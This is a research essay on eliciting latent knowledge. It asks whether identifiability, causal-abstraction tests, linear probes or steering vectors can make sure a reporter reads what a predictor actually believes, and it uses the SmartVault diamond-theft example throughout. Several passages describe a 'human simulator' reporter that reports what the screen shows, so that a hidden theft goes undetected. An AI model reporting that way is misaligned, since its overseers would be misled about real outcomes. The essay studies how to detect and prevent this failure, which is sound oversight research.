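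Identifiability is not sufficient for honest translation. If D and S are the true factors, the encoding (D, S) recovers them perfectly, but the two readings are still equally simple. Identifiability isn't necessary either, because (D, D xor S) mixes the factors and still leads to the honest rule. Consistency doesn't guarantee honesty. If every training run produced (D xor S, S), the simplest reader would be wrong in the same way every time.

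Counting tampering (D xor S) as a variable does not break the tie if the predictor's state also holds D and S, because a reader can still copy either one. One could argue that the diamond and the tampering are the real factors, since together they determine what the screen shows. The identified encoding would then be (D, D xor S), which gives the right answer. But the SmartVault's predictor has to forecast the video, so it must compute S somewhere as well.

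In a real predictor, the honest reading may well be the complicated one. A commenter on the forum post *implications of automated ontology identification* argues that, in the vault example, the direct translator may have to work from a huge and sophisticated predictor, so a strong demand for simplicity could rule it out.

### When two laboratories must agree

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, propose judging identifiability by task. They define a task as a rule for choosing points in the latent space and a computation on those points. A task is identifiable if any two models that give the same distribution of data also give the same output for the task. For such a task, two research groups could fit different but equivalent models and still reach the same conclusion.

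They work through several tasks, which tolerate very different amounts of ambiguity:

- **Testing independence.** Some methods for finding the direction of causation test whether an observed quantity is independent of one latent variable. Rescaling or bending each latent variable separately doesn't change the answer, so the task tolerates that much ambiguity.
- **Setting a variable to a fixed value.** Both groups set the latent variables to the same chosen values and decode the result. In general they get different data, because the numbers have no shared meaning.
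- **Shifting a variable.** Each group encodes the same image, raises one latent variable by a fixed amount and decodes. For the results to agree for every image and every shift, the two encodings may differ only by adding a constant. A change of units is already too much.

This criterion tests for consistency, meaning whether the groups agree with each other. Xi and Bloem-Reddy are wary of asking for the true factors because, they point out, this requires a philosophical commitment to the latent variables being real and assuming that the model contains the process that generated the data.

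They also show that complete agreement is possible with flexible nonlinear decoders. They call a model *strongly identifiable* if each observation has only one possible latent code. One of their constructions resembles the earlier example of height and weight percentiles. If all groups fix the order of the measurements and the distribution of the latent variables in advance, only one increasing map of this kind exists, and every group finds it. If the groups had agreed to start with weight, they would all have found a different map. Groups using a strongly identifiable model can therefore all find the same latent codes even when those codes depend on an arbitrary choice.

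### Identifying distances instead of variables

In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) identify the relations between points in the latent space instead of the latent variables themselves. They measure the length of a path through that space by decoding it and adding up how far the decoded data move. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

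Suppose the data lie on a half-circle of radius 1, and one model stores the angle while another stores its cube. The first model stores points at angles of 0, 1 and 2 radians as 0, 1 and 2, which are evenly spaced. The second stores them as 0, 1 and 8, so the gaps are 1 and 7. Once decoded, both gaps are arcs of length 1 in either model. In general, two models with the same data distribution decode onto the same surface, so they agree about lengths, angles and volumes measured on it. The main condition is that the decoder never sends two latent points to the same output. Straight-line distances between latent codes are identifiable only if the surface has no curvature.

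Syrota and colleagues tested this by training 30 models from different random seeds and comparing distances between the same 100 pairs of test images. They did this for handwritten digits, with a decoder that met their conditions, and for photographs of faces, with one that might not. In both cases the decoded distances varied less between models than the straight-line distances did, with t-statistics of −8.64 and −22.33. (They made this the null hypothesis of their test, so the reported p-values of 1.00 are not evidence in themselves, but t-statistics of that size are.)

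Some readers need only the distances between scenes. For example, a reader that gives each scene the answer of the nearest labelled scene would give the same answers on every equivalent model, even though no one had identified any variables.

For ELK, the method is limited because it measures changes in the model's output. If replacing the diamond with a perfect fake leaves the video unchanged, the path between the two states has length zero, and the condition on the decoder excludes such pairs. People also have to choose how to measure differences in the data. Syrota and colleagues add that their geometry has no preferred coordinates, which makes it hard to apply to causal questions about which factors are independent.

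### Reading one model, then another

Reading a single fixed model with good labels requires neither identifiable nor consistent variables. Good labels include scenes in which D and S differ. A reader that copies S will disagree with those labels whatever the encoding, so it is enough that the state contains D and that the reader is flexible enough to extract it. (A reader that is too flexible causes a different problem, since it may be able to fit almost anything.) The encoding still affects how many labels are needed. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) estimate in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that matching a network to ℓ yes-or-no concepts could take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if its variables do not line up with the concepts, but only on the order of ℓ if they do.

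Reusing a reader on a new model or a later checkpoint does require the models' representations to be consistent, up to a map that someone can find. We can find this map without labels by running both models on the same inputs and fitting a map from the new model's states to the old one's. We then apply the old reader to the mapped states. If the models' final layers meet the conditions of the linear theorem, for example, the map can be a matrix.

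However, the result depends heavily on which inputs we use to fit the map. Suppose the old model holds (D, S) and has an honest reader that copies D, while the new model holds (D xor S, S). If we fit the map on ordinary scenes, where D always equals S, the simplest way to reconstruct D is to copy S. The transferred reader then reports what the screen shows, which makes it a human simulator even though no one gave it a wrong label.

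Because the map needs no labels, we can also fit it on strange scenes that nobody knows how to judge. Once these include some in which D and S differ, copying S no longer fits. If the only such scenes are thefts, the linear map S minus (D xor S) still fits all of them. But it gives −1 instead of 1 when the diamond is present and not shown. Only a nonlinear map fits both kinds of mismatch, so we have to include some scenes of each kind, though we don't have to know which scenes they are.

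### Naming variables

Naming a network's variables without training a reader for each concept requires much more. The variables have to be fixed up to reordering and some simple rescaling, and they also have to match the concepts people use. Marconato, Passerini and Teso separate these two requirements. The true factors behind a photograph of an apple include the processes that ripened it. Most people don't know those processes but do know the concept of redness, which isn't one of the true factors. A model that recovered every true factor might therefore have no variable for redness.

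The paper describes naming as a game in which a person has one knob for each of their own concepts and watches the machine's variables while turning each knob. If a variable responds to only one knob, and rises or falls steadily as the knob turns, the person can give it that knob's name. Disentanglement guarantees only that the variable responds to one knob. A variable could depend on height alone and still take the values 7, 3 and 9 at heights of one, two and three metres, so nobody could predict its value at the next height. Duplicate variables don't cause a problem, such as one that holds a temperature in Celsius and another that holds it in Fahrenheit, and a pair of polar coordinates can share the name "position".

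A variable trained on accurate labels can still carry information that its name doesn't describe. In earlier experiments that Marconato and colleagues discuss, variables for the shape and size of a small figure were trained with full labels on images where the figure stayed in the centre. When the figure later moved, these variables helped to predict a label that depended only on its position.

Even when the variables are identified, someone still has to match each one to a concept, which takes at least some labelled examples. If the variables are merely consistent, a name given in one training run carries over to the next, but perhaps none of the variables represents the named concept. Neither case requires perfect alignment. Marconato and colleagues note that people communicate well despite small differences in meaning, and that concepts which never appear in an explanation need not match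 at all.

### Intervening on a concept

Suppose an auditor starts from a scene in which the diamond is present and shown on the screen, and wants to see what the predictor forecasts when the diamond is gone. Let D be 1 if the diamond is present and S be 1 if the screen shows it. In the encoding (D, S), setting D to 0 turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), a hidden theft. In the encoding (D, D xor S), where the second variable records tampering, setting D to 0 turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), an empty vault that looks empty on the screen. The auditor reads D correctly in both models but gets different results, because the first intervention holds the screen fixed and the second holds the tampering fixed. Intervening on a concept therefore requires knowing what should stay the same, as well as the function of the state that is enough to read it.

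*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) requires each recovered variable or block of variables to keep a causal meaning, but does not require exact recovery. It allows the variables to be reordered and each one to be transformed separately. This standard may be too loose for numerical estimates. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) argues that an identifiability guarantee is necessary but not sufficient for using a recovered variable in place of the real one, for example to estimate the average effect of a treatment. Suppose the recovered variable is the square of the real one. If one treatment has outcomes 0 and 2 and another has outcomes 1 and 1, both have a real average of 1, but their recovered averages are 2 and 1.

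The model's causal structure matters too. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a person knows that heating metal changes its colour. The machine has correctly aligned variables for temperature and colour but no causal link between them, so changing its temperature variable does not change its colour variable.

So it is risky to assume that one can control a concept because a probe can detect it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer whose activations predict when a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. Changing the activations might then have no effect on whether the model refuses.

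### Extrapolating past what people can check

When people can no longer label answers as correct or incorrect, no property of the variables is enough on its own to ensure correct translation. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumes that the human and the AI share the same variables, and training can still produce the human simulator. They illustrate the setting with an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. If its developers see only the same reports, they can't check an answer about sunshine against the actual sunshine, so the reward can depend only on what the reports suggest.

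Methods with identifiability guarantees have a similar limit. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts, and they provably recover the quantities that vary, up to reordering and rescaling. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method will not recover them separately. The same is true of D and S, which always change together in the labelled scenes.

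The predictor's own training data may have included plenty of tampering, and the predictor may represent D separately as a result. That makes the honest reading available, but the labels still give no reason to prefer it. Selecting it takes something else, such as a convenient encoding or a penalty on the wrong kind of reporter.

### Should researchers demand identifiability?

Joshi and colleagues think researchers who make claims about a model's internals should state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions would reveal it, and which alternatives the evidence can't distinguish. Otherwise, a method may work in one test and then fail because the test measured something else. They point to probes that read a concept accurately even though steering along the same direction has no reliable effect. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that under strong identifiability, equivalent models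 would agree on every task based on the latent variables. That would help an auditor who can't list all the questions in advance.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, take the opposite view and call strong identifiability "rarely the right target". They imagine a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block around a table. Two models may store the blocks in opposite slots, but they lead to the same predictions and decisions if each model's actions refer to the right slots, so the models don't need to be identical. Kori and Russo recommend aiming for the weakest equivalence that preserves the prediction, intervention or decision someone cares about. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) similarly seeks to identify only the variables a task depends on. Controlling a robot arm, for example, requires the position of its gripper but not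 the lighting. Identifying fewer variables allows weaker assumptions.

For the weaker target, Kori and Russo require the same alignment to hold across all parts of the model. If one model swaps the slots in its representation but not in its actions, each part may be correct up to reordering, but the robot will still push the blue block when it should push the red one.

For ELK, the case against requiring fully identified variables seems stronger to the extent that the task is to answer plain questions about one particular model, but we still need to state what remains ambiguous. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) suggests a way to combine these two positions. We can ask whether all the best solutions to the learning problem share the properties we want, rather than whether learning recovers the "true" variables. For the vault, the property would be that the reader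 people end up training reads D. The three encodings in the table fit the data equally well, but only (D, D xor S) has this property.

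## Can a flexible enough reader find any concept in any network?

If a network gives different inputs different activations, an unrestricted reader can find any concept that depends only on the input. The reader can compute the concept itself, so its success is weak evidence about what the network computes.

Take the four scenes in the vault again, with D for whether the diamond is there and S for whether the screen shows it. If a network stores the pair (D, S), the scenes sit at the corners of a square. Every yes-or-no concept sorts these corners into two groups, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to do that, counting the two that give every corner the same answer. A reader that can compute any function finds all 16. A linear reader, which draws one straight line and answers "yes" on one side of it, finds 14. It misses D xor S and its opposite, because no line separates one pair of diagonal corners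 from the other. (If the network also stored D xor S as a third number, a linear reader would find all 16 too.)

Twenty scenes can be labelled in over a million ways, and the unrestricted reader still finds every labelling. The network doesn't need any training for this, because the reader only requires different inputs to produce different activations, and random weights usually ensure that.

### Swapping values between two runs

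Because reading alone proves so little, many researchers also check whether the network uses the concept. Their main framework is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

Sutter and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four items, and the network has to say whether the first pair matches if and only if the second pair does. One candidate algorithm first computes "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", then compares the two answers. Here is how to test for the first of these variables:

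1. Run the network on a base input such as A, A, B, B. Both pairs match, so the output is "true".
2. Run it on a source input such as A, B, C, C, whose first pair doesn't match.
3. At some layer, apply the alignment map to both sets of activations. Copy the numbers that are supposed to hold "the first pair matches" from the source run into the base run.
4. Undo the map and run the remaining layers. In the algorithm, the first answer is now "no" and the second is still "yes", so the network should output "false".

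This is an *interchange intervention*, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm requires. Researchers usually find the alignment map by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. They then measure the accuracy on new swaps.

### Why an unrestricted map always passes

Sutter and colleagues' theorem that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm covers swaps whose values come from real inputs. It rests on five assumptions:

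- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. The authors prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
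- The network gives the right answers on the task.

These are fairly mild. The second would fail at a layer where the SmartVault's predictor represents the real diamond and a perfect fake identically, but it is plausible for earlier layers.

To construct the map, the proof first gives every activation vector that can occur a new code in which each number alone identifies the whole vector. Suppose the base run has the code (1, 1) and the source run has (2, 2). Copying the first number from the source run into the base run gives (2, 1), a code that no input produces. The map must turn this code back into some activation vector, and the proof can use any unused vector from which the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm requires. There is always one left, because the codes can be listed one by one, while the vectors that produce each output are too many to list.

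The finished map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network's only contribution is to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

### What trained maps manage in practice

Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity to see how much of this carries over. They used reversible neural networks for the non-linear maps so that they could undo the mapping after each swap.

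With linear maps, the third layer of a network trained on the hierarchical equality task appeared to no longer hold the equality variables in a usable form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network held these variables. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

On one rival algorithm, however, every kind of map scored only about 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. This algorithm keeps the whole first item and then computes the answer in one step. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps fitted over 99% of them, but when trained on 1.28 million it fitted no more than 55%. The researchers conclude that the map was too small for the function the proof describes. The readers that people can build are therefore flexible, but they have substantial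 limits.

The second task was *indirect object identification*. A text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smaller models never learn the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, which can't do the task at all. (Accuracy was lower on the two small models after full training, perhaps because their activations had become harder to tell apart. One of five further training seeds of the largest model gave no alignment, which the authors put down to poor training of the map.)

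In the largest model, the ability appeared about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the first step onward. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Simpler maps therefore become sufficient as the model learns.

The clearest case involves networks whose intermediate steps the researchers already knew. "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" always has the same value as "Q and (P or R)", but the intermediate steps differ. The researchers trained one network to use the first formula internally and another to use the second. Linear maps distinguished the networks, scoring perfectly for the formula each had learned and about 75% and 65% for the wrong one. Non-linear maps scored perfectly or almost perfectly for both formulas in both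 networks.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Restricting the test to linear maps makes it informative, but it may then miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Without the restriction, the test is almost uninformative, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow in between.

### Many explanations with simple maps

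Explanations can be ambiguous even when the map is simple. Méloux and colleagues only divided each neuron's activations into a range for 0 and a range for 1, and they still found thousands of explanations for their small XOR network.

The network contained 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The researchers also tried to place the intermediate steps of the two rival algorithms in every possible set of neurons. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, not counting redundant variants.

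They repeated this with other logic gates, random seeds and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one placement, and none had only one interpretation. Choosing the sparsest subnetwork still left more than one explanation.

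Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so there are far fewer different algorithms than explanations. The networks are also tiny and have a lot of spare capacity for such easy tasks. When the researchers trained a network on more gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four gates. A large model that has to fit many tasks into its weights may therefore leave less room for alternative explanations. But the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

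### Cheap truth in a translator

In ELK the reader has to answer in words, so the freedom to choose a map becomes a freedom to choose what the words refer to. In logic, an interpretation assigns objects to a language's terms, and a sentence is true under that interpretation if the objects are related in the way the sentence describes. Truth in this sense, called *model-theoretic truth*, is easy to obtain, because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation.

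In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the teacher's answers correspond to the sentences, the predictor's internal state to the stock of objects, and the reporter to the interpretation. A reporter that only translates would look up what each word stands for in the predictor's state and answer "yes" exactly when the sentence holds. Even if we could guarantee that the reporter works this way, it could still let "the diamond" stand for the predictor's variable for a diamond-shaped patch on the screen, and "the vault" for its variable for the room on the screen. "The diamond is in the vault" would then be true in every labelled scene where the teacher said it was, but it would also stay true after a hidden theft. As with the human simulator, any mistakes in the labels would favour this interpretation.

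A more elaborate reporter could predict the teacher's answer to each question, then choose an interpretation for that question that makes the answer true. It would be a human simulator whose answers are never false under its own interpretations. Speakers of a foreign language can correct someone learning it, but here all the feedback comes from the teacher's side.

### Rabbits, reference and natural properties

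Philosophers have argued about a similar freedom since the mid-twentieth century, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The translator could write down "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and both would fit all the speaker's responses equally well, since a rabbit is never present without its parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

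Hilary Putnam made the problem more general by showing that we can change what the terms of our best theory refer to without changing the truth value of any of its sentences. Adding a further requirement doesn't help, he argued, because the words that state it also need interpreting.

David Lewis replied that the candidates are not equally good, because some properties are more natural than others. The right interpretation is the eligible one, which assigns the most natural properties. For example, if "grue" means green until some future date and blue after it, then everything people have so far called green is also grue. But greenness is the more natural property, so the word "green" means green rather than grue.

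Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a speaker and asked what those facts determine about the speaker's beliefs and meanings. Someone with full access to a network's weights is in much the same position. But Lewis took it as a basic fact that some properties are natural, which gives no way to measure naturalness in a set of activations. Naturalness also wouldn't clearly favour the diamond over a picture of it, since a picture on a screen is a fairly ordinary thing too.

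Much of Quine's indeterminacy is harmless for ELK. A thief who takes the diamond also takes its undetached parts, so a reporter gives the same answer under either translation. Lewis accepted that some mild indeterminacy of this kind would remain. An interpretation is worrying if it agrees with the intended one in the labelled scenes but gives a different answer about the theft. There is a fact about which answer is right, even if it can't be determined from the labels. The difficulty therefore seems closer to drawing a conclusion from too little evidence than to Quine's claim that there is no fact to find.

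### Would a simpler map solve it?

Limiting the map's complexity rules out the lookup table. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that alignment maps are not unique, and its definition of a representation allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector and so can't amplify a faint signal.

However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) shows that limiting the reader to linear maps is not enough. The paper starts with a language model that chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. It then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the neuron can't affect anything. Let n be the model's activation for number, −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and let g be the extra neuron's activation, −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman".

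Suppose an alignment map rotates these two axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is proportional to g + n and the other to n − g. The base sentence is about a man (g = −3, n = −1) and the source sentence is about a woman (g = 3, n = −1). Copying the first coordinate from source to base sets g + n to 2, while n − g stays at 2. Solving for the original values gives g = 0 and n = 2, so the model switches from "is" to "are". The map used the idle neuron to detect gender and moved the result into the direction that controls number, so the model only appears to use gender to choose the verb.

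They call this a *parasite feature*. It needs one direction that separates inputs by the concept and another that steers the output, and both can exist without anyone adding a neuron by hand. They found such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

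Some of these cases may not be mistakes. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, and Sutter and colleagues admit that such independence is hard to define for a deep network. They also mention an earlier reply to similar examples, that an intervention may legitimately use directions that are normally inactive. That seems reasonable for controlling the model, but much less so for learning what it believes.

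### Would new inputs expose a false reading?

A more promising reply is to require that a map work on new inputs, because a lookup table has no entries for them. In the main experiments on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even a complex map failed on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one still did reasonably well. This is the paper's best evidence that something about a trained network separates a real alignment from a memorised one.

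Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take a similar view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They connect the choice of permitted maps to an old debate about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. An early answer was that there only has to be some mapping under which the system's states follow the computation's steps. Many philosophers concluded from a series of "triviality arguments" that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues think the question is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

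But generalising well doesn't show that a reading is the intended one. The idle gender neuron would separate men from women as well in new sentences as in old ones. A reader that copies S also does well on new scenes until one shows a theft and somebody labels it correctly.

### Would the network's own computation decide?

One could also require that a variable play its supposed role while the network runs normally. This would exclude the idle neuron, which does nothing until someone intervenes. It wouldn't exclude every rival interpretation, because several ways of dividing the same computation into variables can be accurate.

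Geiger and colleagues give an example with the equality task on four binary inputs. One circuit computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair does, and then compares them. Another circuit computes B₁ and the final answer directly from the inputs, without computing B₂ separately. Comparing B₁ with the final answer always gives B₂, so the second circuit's variables are an invertible re-encoding of the first's. The translation between them also preserves the effects of interventions, provided that an intervention can change a rule as well as fix a value. Setting B₂ to 1 in the first circuit, for instance, corresponds to making the stored answer copy B₁ in the second, which changes a rule. Someone who allows only interventions that fix values will therefore accept fewer translations.

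*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. Even when two models agree exactly under corresponding interventions, their agreement may not determine where the more detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one. Determining that also requires assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables.

Researchers could also look for evidence in a network's training history. They could follow the network from an early stage, when it is easier to understand, and note when each variable appears and which data produced it. The Pythia results give this approach some support, since a linear map began to work at around the time the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust the linear map, but they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model,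 so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Their experiments suggest a simple control, fitting the same reader to an untrained copy of the network. If the reader does equally well there, it is probably computing the concept on its own. In the vault example, this control could detect a reporter that works out from the raw video what a person would conclude. It would miss a reporter that copies S from the trained predictor, because a predictor trained to forecast the video does compute S.

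## Does linear readability of concepts remove the ambiguity?

Linear readability removes only part of the ambiguity. If a linear map takes one network's activations to another's, every linear probe on the first network has an exact counterpart on the second. But several linear probes can fit the same labels and still give different outputs on other inputs, as truth probes did in 2026 experiments on language models.

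### What happens to a probe when the encoding changes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector f by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·f. Suppose a second network holds Af instead, where A is an invertible matrix. To carry the probe over, Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use the rule that also applied to the final layers of models with equal outputs:

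w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The score stays the same because the inverse cancels A: w′·(Af) = w·(A⁻¹Af) = w·f.

Let f = (3, 1), and let w = (1, 1) be a probe for whether the diamond is present. The score is 3 + 1 = 4. Let the second network store the sum of the two numbers and twice the second number, so that A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). Its activation is then (4, 2). The rule turns the probe into (1, 0), which uses only the first number and gives 4 again. The old probe would give 4 + 2 = 6 on the new activation.

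However, training a new probe on the second network may not produce (1, 0), because most training procedures penalise large weights, and the size of a weight depends on the units the network uses. Yao and colleagues point out that the usual penalty breaks the rule unless A preserves distances, as a rotation does. This is also why the widest-margin probe in the vault example switched to reading the screen when the network stored S in different units.

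Steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour, follow a different rule. If v has a given effect in the first network, Av has the same effect in the second. Probes and steering vectors are lists of numbers of the same length, so people often use a probe's weights as a steering vector. Let u = (1, −1) be a second probe, for whether the lamp is on. Adding the diamond probe's weights, (1, 1), to the first network's activations raises the diamond score by 2 and leaves the lamp score unchanged. In the second network, the diamond and lamp probes are (1, 0) and (1, −1), and adding the diamond probe's weights raises both scores by 1.

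### Angles between concepts

In the first network the diamond and lamp probes are at right angles, since (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0. In the second they are 45 degrees apart. Yet both networks give the same two scores on every input, so the angle reveals nothing about how the concepts are related. Which measurements are safe depends on which changes of encoding count as harmless:

| Harmless changes (besides shifts) | Measurements that stay the same |
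|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | How many dimensions the activations span; canonical correlations between two networks |
| Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling | The above, plus angles, nearest neighbours and the leading principal components |
| Rotation and reflection only | All of these, plus distances and the lengths of steering vectors |

In a transformer's attention heads, vectors called queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose therefore doesn't change the model's output. Yao and colleagues conclude that the cosine similarity of two keys is not a property of the function the model computes.

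One could reply that training produces one particular network, whose angles are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that researchers should check whether the angles recur across training runs before generalising from them. Even if they recur, the angles might be arbitrary.

Angles are defined by an *inner product*, a rule that also defines lengths in a space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training a language model does not determine which inner product to use. The loss depends only on the next-token probabilities, which stay the same when the unembeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix A and the embeddings by (A⁻¹)ᵀ.

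They propose choosing the inner product by meaning. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Park and colleagues require such concepts to be at right angles. To find a suitable inner product, they assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the value of a separable one. This leads to

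⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. If someone re-encodes the model, this covariance matrix changes too, in just the way needed to keep the angles the same. The formula still involves a choice. With d dimensions, d positive numbers remain free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing them.

They tested the proposal on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using word pairs for 27 concepts. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words pointed in a common direction. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. Adding the vector for gender to the embedding of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

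The steering result shows that the directions affect the model's output, but the right angles between them are weaker evidence than they look. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that random concepts followed the same geometry that a later paper in this line of work had reported for real ones. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of this LLaMA-2 model, typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Multiplying by the inverse covariance also pushes vectors towards right angles. The exceptions are more informative. Concepts involving verbs were not orthogonal to each other, and neither were some pairs of languages. That may be partly because these concepts share words.

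### Concepts that no single direction captures

Some features are not linear in this sense. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week on a circle, and several models place the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. One small recurrent network represents a token's position as a set of concentric shells.

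Whether a linear probe can read such a feature depends on what it has to distinguish. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, a straight line can separate Tuesday from the other six, so a linear probe can detect it. No straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday from the rest, because the two groups are interleaved around the circle. A linear probe for that group would fail even though the network represents the day perfectly.

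The choice of concept can also make a linear representation look non-linear. OthelloGPT is a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The first linear probes, for whether a square held a black or a white piece, were only 62–75% accurate, but later probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. A piece's colour is the xor of whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't compute an xor that the network hasn't stored.

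Researchers have found linear maps for only some relations. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, they found one that takes the representation of a country to that of its capital, but none that takes a company to its chief executive. The difference seems to depend on how often the two names occur together in the training data.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses the weaker hypothesis that an activation is a sum of ordinary directions and curved, multidimensional components. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that "some features are linear" can't be refuted, because anyone can say that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. They want each claim to specify a model, layer, feature and set of inputs.

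### Readable but not used

A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a speech model, and the best ones identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These two scores are not on a common scale, so the difference between them doesn't show that the speaker matters more to the model.

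A probe may also succeed by reading a feature that is correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for "noun" could be recognising particular words. Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the procedure by predicting the activations from a list of known features, then removing one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the prediction becomes. In their experiments, syntax and vocabulary each contributed information that the other did not. This method makes it easier to separate correlated features, but finding out what the model does with them still requires an intervention.

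In the vault example, confusing correlated features is the more serious of the two problems. A reporter could be useful even if it read information that the predictor never uses, as long as that information was about the diamond and not the screen.

### Why concepts might be linear in the first place

The all-or-none theorem says that models with equal outputs share certain linear properties, without explaining why any of them has such a property. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive linear readability from an account of how text comes about. In their model, a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic, tense and sentiment, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y. The derivation starts from the dot-product form of a language model's last step:

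1. For any combination of concepts c, Bayes' rule gives p(y | x) = p(y | c) p(c | x) / p(c | x, y).
2. Take the logarithm of both sides and average over all combinations, weighting each by its probability given the token y alone. The left side doesn't contain c, so it stays the same.
3. Subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀. The left side becomes f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), the linear measurement of the embedding that also appears in Roeder's theorem.
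4. The right side becomes a weighted sum of the values log p(c | x), plus a constant and a remainder. The weights are p(c | y) − p(c | y₀).
5. With enough different tokens, solve these equations for f(x).

If the remainder is small, the result is

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket is a list with one entry for each combination of concepts. The embedding is thus roughly a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the concepts. If two texts differ in only one yes-or-no concept, their embeddings differ along a direction that belongs to that concept, so a linear probe can read it.

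The assumptions are substantial:

- **Concepts carry everything.** Once the concepts are known, the earlier text gives no further information about the next token. In real text, the next token may repeat an unusual name from earlier, so the "concepts" would have to include its spelling.
- **Perfect prediction.** The model has learned the true next-token probabilities, and its unembeddings satisfy the diversity condition.
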